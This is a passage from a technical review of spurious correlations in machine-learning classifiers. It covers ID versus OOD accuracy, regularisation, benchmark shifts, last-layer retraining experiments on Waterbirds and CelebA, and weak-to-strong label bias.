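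*Accuracy on the wrong line* simulates a directed shift whose mean in each nuisance coordinate is −0.25 times the sign of the trained weight, so the test data depend on the model being tested. The shift also pushes every input towards the negative class, which lowers accuracy on positive examples and raises it on negative ones. In the main simulation, which used noisy labels, OOD accuracy stayed within about two points of 50 per cent, which suggests that the classifier labelled nearly everything negative (own reasoning). When Sanyal and colleagues rotated the shift away from the weights, the inverse relation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy weakened beyond 45° and became positive near 90°. With clean labels, the relation was positive at every angle.

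The image experiments are a better test because they don't construct the shift from the weights. On ColoredMNIST, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths until they made no training errors. Across the networks, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when 0 or 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, and negatively correlated at 20 and 25 per cent. OOD accuracy fell from above 85 per cent with clean labels to just over 40 per cent at the highest noise level.

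For satellite images, one study tied the type of building or site to the region of the world in 90 per cent of the training images and fine-tuned about 400 pretrained networks. It then varied the labels, the fit and the spurious correlation.

| Training data and fit | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| clean labels, every example fitted | positive |
| noisy labels, every example fitted | negative |
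| noisy labels, not every example fitted | positive, but weaker than with clean labels |
| noisy labels, no spurious correlation | close to zero |

In this data set, the negative relation appeared only when wrong labels, a spurious correlation and interpolation were all present. The noise level was extreme, however, since each label had a 0.5 probability of being corrupted. Even at that level, either stopping training early or limiting the model's size restored a positive relation.

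More training data can also improve OOD accuracy. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM's OOD accuracy on the paper's own version of ColoredMNIST rose from 69 per cent with 500 training examples to 90 per cent with 2,000. ERM trailed a model given the digits in grey by 13 points with 500 examples and by 3 points with 2,000.

### Regularisation and the choice of the best validation loss

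Limiting the size of the weights helps against memorised noise, but it can also increase reliance on a spurious feature. Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli show this in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. In their model, the label depends only on the invariant part of the input, plus some noise. The spurious part is correlated with the invariant part but adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant part provides.

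Without the penalty (λ = 0), and with enough examples for a unique solution, the average reliance on the spurious part is zero, because the fitted weights equal the true weights plus a term that comes only from label noise and averages to zero. As λ rises from zero, the model starts to rely on the spurious part. When λ becomes very large, this reliance vanishes because all the weights shrink towards zero.

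A case with one invariant and one spurious feature shows why (own calculation). Let each have variance 1 and let their correlation be ρ, with a true weight of 1 on the invariant feature and 0 on the spurious one. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives the spurious feature the weight

ρλ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

Spreading a given prediction over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting all of it on one. With correlation ρ = 0.9 and penalty strength λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.23. On data like the training data, these weights add only 0.015 to the squared error. If the two features become independent at test time, the same weights add 0.126, over eight times as much.

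With unlimited data the best penalty λ would be zero, but with a finite and noisy sample some penalty usually lowers the ID loss. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest ID loss falls where the model's reliance on the spurious part is positive and still rising with λ. Tuning λ on ID validation data therefore produces a model that uses the spurious feature. A slightly smaller λ would reduce that use and raise the ID loss only a little.

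The paper shows that a model's reliance on spurious features gives a lower bound on its OOD error. Let C be the covariance the paper uses to measure reliance. If the label and the output both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on data with independent parts is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For C = 0.5 this bound is 0.27, while a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

They also prove that an over-parameterised random-features model behaves like ridge regression with an effective penalty that depends on the model's size. Large models may therefore still have the problem even without an explicit penalty.

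This seems to conflict with the findings of Yang and colleagues, who reduced reliance on rare patterns by penalising large weights, but the models differ. In theirs, the pattern carries information about the label that the invariant feature lacks, and its variance is small, so a penalty shrinks its weight the most. In Bombari and Mondelli's model, the unpenalised solution already does not use the spurious part. Even for linear models, whether more regularisation makes a classifier more robust depends on the data.

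### When interpolation is harmless under a shift

Fitting noisy labels exactly does not always ruin OOD performance. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study over-parameterised linear regression under *covariate shift*, where the input distribution changes but the relation between the full input and the label does not. They prove that ridge regression can fit noisy training data and still predict well on the shifted data if the covariance of the test inputs satisfies certain structural conditions. Their bounds reproduce the known results for no shift and for models with fewer parameters than examples.

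The interpolation example illustrates what such a condition has to rule out (own calculation). With 4,000 training examples, the memorising weights add a random part to the score with a standard deviation of 1.26 times the test noise level. If the test noise stays at the training level of 0.1, a margin of 1 is nearly eight standard deviations, so errors are negligible. Accuracy falls to 94 per cent at a test noise level of 0.5 and to 79 per cent at a level of 1. Memorisation is harmless as long as the test inputs vary little in the directions that store it.

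For a broader family of test covariances, Tang and colleagues prove that the excess error of ridge regression shrinks only like 1/√n, while that of principal component regression shrinks like 1/n. Principal component regression finds the directions in which the inputs vary most and fits the labels using only those, so it can store little noise in the others.

These guarantees address a different kind of shift from the one in *Malign Overfitting*, where the relation between the label and a spurious direction changes. In the two-feature model, reversing the correlation between background and label is not covariate shift, because it can change the most likely label for the same photograph.

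### Do common benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

If a malign feature makes the two accuracies diverge, a benchmark on which they rise together may lack one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack such a feature. Ordinary ERM often has the highest OOD accuracy on them, which the paper attributes to test sets that lack the intended kind of shift. In the theory of an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is reliable when the non-causal correlations reverse in the test data or lose enough of their signal-to-noise ratio. Such benchmarks do not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. Both the reversal and the weakening appeared in the two-feature model above.

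Benchmarks also differ in how visible the spurious feature is. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes the spurious signal in ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds as simple and strongly shifting. It describes the shifts in collections such as DomainBed, a standard suite for testing OOD methods, as subtle and spread over many dimensions.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (October 2025) reports that many of the usual benchmarks contain harmful shifts in part of the test set, which qualifies the view that they lack such shifts. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per data set and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. They then used a search procedure, OODSelect, to look for a subset of a given size on which the models with higher ID accuracy did worst. The table gives the largest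 subsets with a correlation below −0.3 between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset. The shares are calculated from the counts.

| Data set | Shifted test data | Test examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
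| VLCS | photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | sketches instead of pictures | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the selected subset. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions and with an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

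The procedure searches for inverse relations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, so finding some is not surprising by itself, but two controls make the result more credible. The final test used different models from the search, so the pattern holds for new models. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was weakly positive on subsets of the most often misclassified images, so the selected images are not just the difficult or mislabelled ones. An inverse relation still doesn't show which feature is responsible.

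The two-feature model predicts such a split (own calculation). With p = 0.1, moving θ from 0° to 30° raises OOD accuracy from 84.1 to 88.7 per cent but lowers accuracy on the reversed tenth of examples from 84.1 to 64.3 per cent. The feature is benign on the whole test set but would be malign on a test set of only reversed examples.

### Choosing a model by validation accuracy

Miller and colleagues' results suggested improving ID accuracy and letting OOD accuracy follow, and Wenzel and colleagues gave the same advice. This is reasonable when the new data come from nearly the same process as the old, as with a newly collected version of a test set, but it fails when the candidate models differ mainly in how much they use a feature whose link to the label may not hold in the new data.

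In the two-feature model, choosing by ID accuracy always selects θ = 45° when s_v = s_s, whatever p is. The resulting loss of OOD accuracy depends strongly on p. With p = 0.1, the selected model has an OOD accuracy of 87.9 per cent, and the best possible model has 88.7. With p = 0.5, the selected model has 71.1 per cent, and a model that ignores the background has 84.1. Here, a model at θ = 15° would have 3 points less ID accuracy than the selected model but 11 points more OOD accuracy.

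ID validation data cannot reveal which of these situations applies, because ID accuracy does not depend on p. A modest number of labelled examples from the new setting can reveal a large loss of accuracy. With 200 examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 80 per cent is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a loss of 13 points but not one of 0.8. If no such examples are available, accuracy on known minority groups can be used instead, but only for spurious features that have already been identified.

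Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures during development, such as accuracy on different data sources, rather than one. The *Spawrious* benchmark tuned its baselines for the highest ID accuracy, with every method reaching 98 to 99 per cent, and then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that this design could not have revealed a trade-off, because the tuning had discarded every model that gave up some ID accuracy. A fair test of a method's robustness must compare checkpoints from the whole of training on both ID and shifted data.

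## What trained networks contain, and what retraining the last layer recovers

A network may do badly on minority examples because its hidden layers hold too little information about the invariant feature, or because they hold enough but the last layer gives it too little weight. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, so researchers keep the hidden layers fixed, retrain the last layer on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, and measure how much accuracy on minority examples recovers.

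Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this experiment into the repair called deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the unbalanced training set, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. For every image in a held-out set, record the numbers that the last layer used to receive, which are the network's *representation* of the image.
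3. Balance the held-out set by keeping all of the smallest group and drawing equally many examples from each of the others.
4. Rescale each number to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a logistic regression from the representation to the label. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights lets the fit drop irrelevant features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

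The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune, and only the held-out set needs group labels.

### What the models predict

Suppose that the hidden layers contain separate neurons for the two features, as in the simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar. The last layer then has the loss that Qiu and colleagues analysed, with weights γ_inv and γ_spu on the two features. On balanced data it is

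½ · ℓ(γ_inv + γ_spu) + ½ · ℓ(γ_inv − γ_spu).

Because ℓ is convex, the loss on balanced data is smallest at γ_spu = 0 for any γ_inv. On the original data, with a minority share of 5 per cent, the best γ_spu never falls below 1.47 (own calculation). Refitting the last layer on balanced data therefore removes a weight that ERM learns because it lowers the loss on the original data.

With noisy features, the same refit gives every group the accuracy of the invariant feature alone, Φ(s_v). Retraining should therefore lower average accuracy a little and raise worst-group accuracy a lot.

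The models also predict that retraining the last layer can fail (own reasoning). If the network never learned the invariant feature, as in the theorem by Deng and colleagues, the last layer receives only as much of it as nearly random weights let through, and retrained accuracy should drop to whatever unrelated features can provide. The faint signal may still be usable if the noise around it is equally faint, because the last layer can rescale it.

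Last-layer retraining can also fail if it uses data from the original training set and the network has memorised the minority examples in that set. Their representations may reflect the memorised labels and be of little use for learning to classify new minority examples.

Feature contamination is the third case. In the earlier example, once a shifted background switches off both neurons, every image has the same representation, so no last layer can recover the label.

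### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested how well an ERM network classifies birds when the background is removed. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of minority-group images, and tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
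|---|---|---|
| balanced | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 5 per cent minority | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| no minority | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without minority examples recognised birds on grey almost as well as the one trained only on such images. When the researchers had the network name the background instead, making the bird the spurious feature, the results were similar (77.4 per cent with a 5 per cent minority, and 36.1 per cent without one). In this data set a pretrained network relies on whichever feature is spurious, so its errors do not come from backgrounds being easier to learn than birds. This behaviour is closer to the Gaussian model, in which a classifier uses every informative feature, than to the models in which the spurious feature is simpler.

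They also found that the network's output on a full test image was close to the sum of its outputs on the bird alone and on the background alone. Many of the theoretical models assume such an additive score, and this result supports the assumption for Waterbirds.

### Benchmark results

The researchers used Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI for the main comparison. In MultiNLI, a classifier must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. GroupDRO needs group labels for the whole training set.

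| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| GroupDRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last layer refitted on held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Last layer refitted on the training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Hidden layers trained without the minority, last layer refitted on the training data | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

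Refitting the last layer on held-out data did about as well as GroupDRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent on Waterbirds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent on CelebA, the trade-off the Gaussian model predicts.

The last two rows are the most useful for the theory. Refitting on examples that the network had already fitted worked much less well on CelebA and CivilComments. Keeping the minority examples out of the first stage and using them only for the last layer improved accuracy on every data set except Waterbirds, where it was almost unchanged. This is expected if ERM stores its minority examples individually, as the models of interpolation imply.

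Retraining more than the last layer did not help. On Waterbirds, refitting the last two layers gave 93.1 per cent, the same as refitting only the last, while training all layers from scratch on the balanced held-out set gave 35.6 per cent. That set is large enough to reweight features the network has already learned, but far too small to learn them from.

### Networks without pretraining

All these networks were pretrained, so they may have learned the invariant feature during pretraining. Two of the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues start from random weights, as the theoretical models do.

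In the first, the upper half of each image shows the spurious feature, a digit 0 or 1. The lower half shows the invariant feature, which is a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. With no minority examples in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Refitting the last layer gave high accuracy for the digits and clothing but not for the vehicles. When minority examples made up 1 or 5 per cent of the training data, accuracy after refitting was close to the best achievable in all three cases.

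A control experiment changes the interpretation of the first of these results. The researchers trained networks on the upper digits alone and then refitted the last layer on the complete images. These networks had not seen the lower halves before the refit, but they reached accuracies of 92.5 per cent for 7 against 9, 92.1 for clothing and 61.4 for vehicles. Networks trained on complete images without minority examples did about equally well on clothing and vehicles, and were clearly better only on the digits, at about 99 per cent. High accuracy on clothing after retraining is therefore no evidence that the network learned the invariant feature. Networks trained with 1 or 5 per cent of minority examples beat the control in every case after retraining, which is good evidence that they learned it.

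The second experiment used a small convolutional network and handwritten digits in five classes, each with its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for different minority shares λ. The last column is the factor by which the invariant feature's growth slows once a network has learned the spurious feature (own calculation from the two-class formula given earlier).

| Minority share λ | ERM | After refitting the last layer | 4λ(1 − λ) |
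|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1 | 93.8 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 66.0 | 92.6 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 40.8 | 91.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 0 |

A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5 per cent. As the minority share fell from 20 to 5 per cent, ERM lost 44 points but the retrained classifier lost only 2, so almost all of the drop came from the last layer. Below 5 per cent, the representation also became worse. This supports Chen and colleagues' theorem that ERM learns the two features together, and the prediction that the invariant feature grows very slowly when the minority is tiny. The remaining 77 per cent at λ = 0 could come from nearly random features, as in the control experiment, or from the first training steps, when learning either feature still reduces the loss.

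Refitting the last layer failed most clearly on Waterbirds without pretraining, where it raised worst-group accuracy only from ERM's 6.9 per cent to 53.9. On CelebA, also without pretraining, it raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8 per cent to 85.0. The researchers attribute the difference to training set size, since Waterbirds has only about 4,800 images. A 5 per cent minority is then about 240 examples, which a large network can easily memorise.

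Retraining also recovers only some information about shape from ImageNet networks, which tend to classify by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images from which style transfer had removed the texture. For test images whose shape and texture conflicted, this raised the share classified by shape from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent, compared with 81.4 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the altered images. Retraining also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 76.0 to 65.1 per cent. Either the representation contains little information about shape, or that information is too entangled with texture for a linear layer to separate.

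### Features from ordinary and from group-robust training

If ERM networks fail mainly in the last layer, training methods that protect the minority should not produce much better hidden layers. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks with ERM, reweighted losses and GroupDRO, then refitting every network's last layer in the same way. They used the four benchmarks above and two harder datasets: satellite images of 62 types of building and land use (FMOW), and chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung.

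On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8 per cent and GroupDRO 90.6. With a refitted last layer, ERM had 91.1 and GroupDRO 90.0. Across all data sets, no method beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best GroupDRO networks, except on FMOW, where the test images also came from later years than the training images. GroupDRO therefore seems to work by finding good weights for features that ERM learns anyway.

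Weight decay, which penalises large weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had a worst-group accuracy about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest once the last layer was refitted. Stopping training early also improved the reweighted methods, mainly by changing the last layer. These results are consistent with the norm-based explanation of interpolation, which takes the features as given and concerns only how a linear classifier combines them. They do not support the idea that networks on these benchmarks suppress the invariant feature.

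Izmailov and colleagues also compared many architectures and forms of pretraining, using 78 networks each for Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each for FMOW and the X-rays. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only loosely related to average accuracy, and many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20 per cent regardless of their average. After refitting, worst-group accuracy rose linearly with average accuracy on every data set except the X-rays. The two-feature model gives a reason for this (own reasoning). Refitting sets every network's weight on the background to zero, so the networks then differ only in how clearly they represent the invariant feature, and better networks represent both features more clearly.

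To test how much of this the networks learned from the benchmark itself, the researchers refitted the last layer of pretrained networks that had not been trained on the benchmark's training images. On Waterbirds, an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 88.2 per cent, compared with 92.9 after fine-tuning. A larger network, ConvNext Large, reached 94.0, and 94.3 after fine-tuning. Its pretraining collection, ImageNet-22k, includes many of the bird species as classes. Waterbirds is therefore a poor test of whether training on spuriously correlated data teaches the invariant feature. CelebA is a somewhat better test, since fine-tuning raised the best result from 88.3 to 92.2 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights did not perform competitively on Waterbirds or FMOW.

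They also refitted the last layer to predict the spurious feature instead of the label. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is the person's gender, many networks' representations contained less information about gender after fine-tuning than before. The theoretical models can't describe this decrease well, because they start with almost no features.

### Which feature a network uses first

Last-layer retraining measures what a trained network contains. Prediction depth, which Murali and colleagues use to measure difficulty, gives some idea of where in the network the answer arises. At each layer, they find the training examples whose activations are most similar to those of a given input and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the first layer from which the vote no longer changes.

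For a ResNet-18, the average depth was 2.2 for MNIST digits, 3.9 for clothing, 5 for KMNIST (Japanese characters), and 6.8 for CIFAR-10 objects. This order predicted which half of the stacked images the network would rely on. In another experiment, Murali and colleagues added a white patch to each KMNIST image, whose position depended on the class. The average depth for a VGG16 (an older image network) fell from about 5 layers to about 1. Its accuracy on characters without patches was about 8 per cent, compared with about 98 per cent for a network trained without patches.

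They also studied a natural example, X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so many positive images show one. The network's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separates sick from healthy patients (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), was 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without. Plots of prediction depth had peaks in the early layers from the first epoch, and heat maps of these layers highlighted drains and irrelevant marks.

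These results support Qiu and colleagues' prediction, made for parities, that networks learn simpler features sooner and rely on them more. The support is indirect because the theorems concern two-layer networks, while prediction depth counts layers in a deep network. Low prediction depth also does not prove that a feature is spurious, since an easy but legitimate task would produce the same early peak. Interpreting the heat maps also takes human judgement.

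A network that relies on an easy feature can still represent the harder one in its hidden layers, as the stacked-image experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues show. The gap between 0.94 and 0.74 on chest X-rays may have a different cause. Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting the last layer barely improved networks trained on X-rays from the same public collection. If the last layer's weight on the drain caused the gap, refitting on balanced data should have closed some of it. Untreated cases may be harder to recognise, or the network may not have learned the signs of the disease well enough. This is a conjecture, because the two studies trained their networks differently.

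### Using the loss to find the minority

The balanced data needed for retraining require group labels. Several methods try to do without them by treating examples with a high loss early in training as the minority. The June 2026 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves a condition under which this works. The theorem concerns very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training (the neural tangent kernel regime), which makes them behave like linear models on fixed features. With β_c and β_s for the strengths of the invariant and spurious features, the condition is

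β_s · (1 − 2λ) > β_c.

A short calculation shows where the condition comes from (own calculation). At the start of training, every margin is zero on average, every loss is log 2, and all examples have equal weight in the gradient. The margin of a majority example then grows at a rate proportional to β_c + (1 − 2λ)β_s, and that of a minority example at a rate proportional to β_c − (1 − 2λ)β_s. If the condition holds, the second rate is negative, so for a while every majority example has an expected loss below log 2 and every minority example has one above log 2, which is the theorem's conclusion. The condition requires β_s to be at least 11 per cent larger than β_c when the minority share is 5 per cent, and at least twice as large when the share is 25 per cent.

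The theorem guarantees only that such a period exists, and it does not define the features' strengths for real images. If the two features are closer in strength, the losses of both groups fall from the start, and the threshold log 2 no longer separates the groups. This fits an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which a network learned two staircase features together and its early mistakes were a poor way to identify the minority.

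The paper also reports a ResNet-50's average output on Waterbirds images of landbirds on land, recorded every few epochs for the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background converged much faster than the output for the bird, which matches the models in which the spurious feature grows first. However, a pretrained ResNet-50 already represents the birds before it sees Waterbirds, so the difference in speed probably reflects how fine-tuning weights the two features more than how it learns them (own reasoning).

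The proposed method trains two networks, the first of which is deliberately biased. After each epoch of its training, every example gets the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so easy examples, which mostly belong to the majority, count more and more. The method then freezes this network and adds the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the second network's output. Examples that the first network classifies well then give the second little to learn, which pushes it towards the invariant feature. Each example's accumulated losses under the two networks determine whether it is kept for an ordinary ERM run.

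On Waterbirds, training on the selected 10 per cent of the data improved ERM's worst-group accuracy by 11.33 per cent. The subset has about 480 images and the full training set has 240 minority examples, so minority examples could make up half of the subset only if the method selected all of them (own calculation). The gain is consistent with the interpolation models, in which changing which examples a classifier has to fit works better than reweighting them. It does not directly test the theorem, which concerns the early losses of a single network.

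### Larger learning rates

Raising the learning rate may be an easier way to reduce reliance on the spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* compares learning rates on artificial data, on modified MNIST and CIFAR-10 images with minority shares of 2.5 or 10 per cent, and on Waterbirds and CelebA. It reports that higher rates consistently improved accuracy where the correlation no longer held and made networks easier to compress. Neurons in the last hidden layer also responded more selectively to a single class. According to the paper, large learning rates help on ordinary benchmarks partly because those benchmarks contain rare, hidden spurious correlations.

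The paper attributes the effect to confident mistakes on minority examples. The models described so far only partly support this explanation (own calculation). For a network that uses only the spurious feature, with λ = 0.025, the average push towards the invariant feature is 0.049 at the network's best score, and half of it comes from the minority. If a large step doubles the score, nearly all of the push comes from the minority, but the total falls to 0.026. Overshooting therefore doesn't by itself speed up learning of the invariant feature, but it does create a strong push to reduce the spurious weight, because the wrong predictions now have large losses and the right ones almost none.

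A simpler possibility is that a larger learning rate only speeds up training. In the analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the length of every training phase is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so a network with a ten times larger rate would get ten times as far in the same number of epochs. It might reach the invariant feature while the slower network still relies on the spurious one. Comparing runs with the same product of learning rate and number of steps would separate this explanation from a special effect of large steps. The theorems don't cover steps large enough to overshoot, because their proofs assume small ones.

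The selectivity of individual neurons is also a different quantity from the information in the whole layer. The result is compatible with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that most training choices hardly affect what a refitted last layer can recover.

### A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels

Retraining on balanced data works only if the labels are right. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study labels that come from another model. A weak pretrained model, the teacher, learns from a small labelled set and then labels a larger one. A stronger pretrained model, the student, is fine-tuned on the larger set with the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* means that the student outperforms its teacher.

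Their theorems concern linear regression on fixed features, with many core features and even more examples. Let λ_lab, λ_unl and λ_test be the minority shares in the labelled, unlabelled and test data, and let D be the squared distance between the two groups in the teacher's representation, in units of the noise. If teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the unlabelled set is very large, the errors are proportional to

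teacher: k + (λ_test − λ_lab)² · D, student: 1 + (λ_unl − λ_lab)² · D,

where k, which is at least 2, grows with the number of group features the teacher uses. The student has the smaller first term because it cannot copy the part of the teacher's random error that depends on those features. The second term arises because the student averages the teacher's errors over its own data. It thus inherits the error that the teacher would make on a mixture with a minority share of λ_unl (own reasoning).

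When λ_unl equals λ_lab, the student always outperforms its teacher, but it can do worse when they differ. With λ_lab = 0.4, λ_unl = 0.1 and a balanced test set, the formulas predict that the student does worse once D exceeds 12.5 · (k − 1). However, D includes only the noise within each group. If the labelled set is a mixture of both groups, the distance between them adds variance to the teacher's training data, which limits the second term. The student would then outperform its teacher for every D in this example (own calculation). With or without this added variance, the general prediction is that the student's advantage shrinks as the two minority shares move apart.

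Unlike the other models, this one has a group feature that marks which group an example belongs to but carries no information about the label, and its teacher's error disappears with enough labelled data. It therefore describes the effects of group imbalance on a finite sample, but does not test what happens when the teacher has learned to use a predictive background.

Liu and colleagues' experiments do include predictive backgrounds. They froze the hidden layers of five pretrained image models and trained only the classification layer. The data sets were Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 (nine broad classes of objects), faces in which age and gender are correlated, and cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student's gain over the teacher grew as the unlabelled set became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on the original unbalanced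 data, the student did better than the teacher if the unlabelled set was just as unbalanced, but its gain shrank as that set approached balance.

The second result differs from last-layer retraining, where balancing the data helps, because the labels come from a teacher that makes mistakes. Suppose that the teacher mislabels 40 per cent of minority photographs according to their background and makes no other errors. In a balanced unlabelled set, the background then disagrees with the teacher's label in 30 per cent of photographs, compared with 50 per cent if the labels were correct (own calculation). The student's data therefore still contain a spurious correlation, and the minority photographs added to balance the set are the ones most often mislabelled.

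As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that limits the influence of wrong labels. The method needs no group labels. It raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4.3 to 11.7 per cent across data sets. The mean relative gain in worst-group accuracy was 21.1 per cent on Waterbirds, 7.7 on cats and dogs, and 3.8 on faces. When the teacher was biased and the unlabelled set balanced, the confident subset contained fewer minority examples than the whole set, which moved λ_unl back towards λ_lab as the theory recommends. Every model kept its hidden layers frozen, so these experiments show how a teacher's bias affects the weights on existing features. They do not test whether full fine-tuning on such labels would also damage the features themselves.
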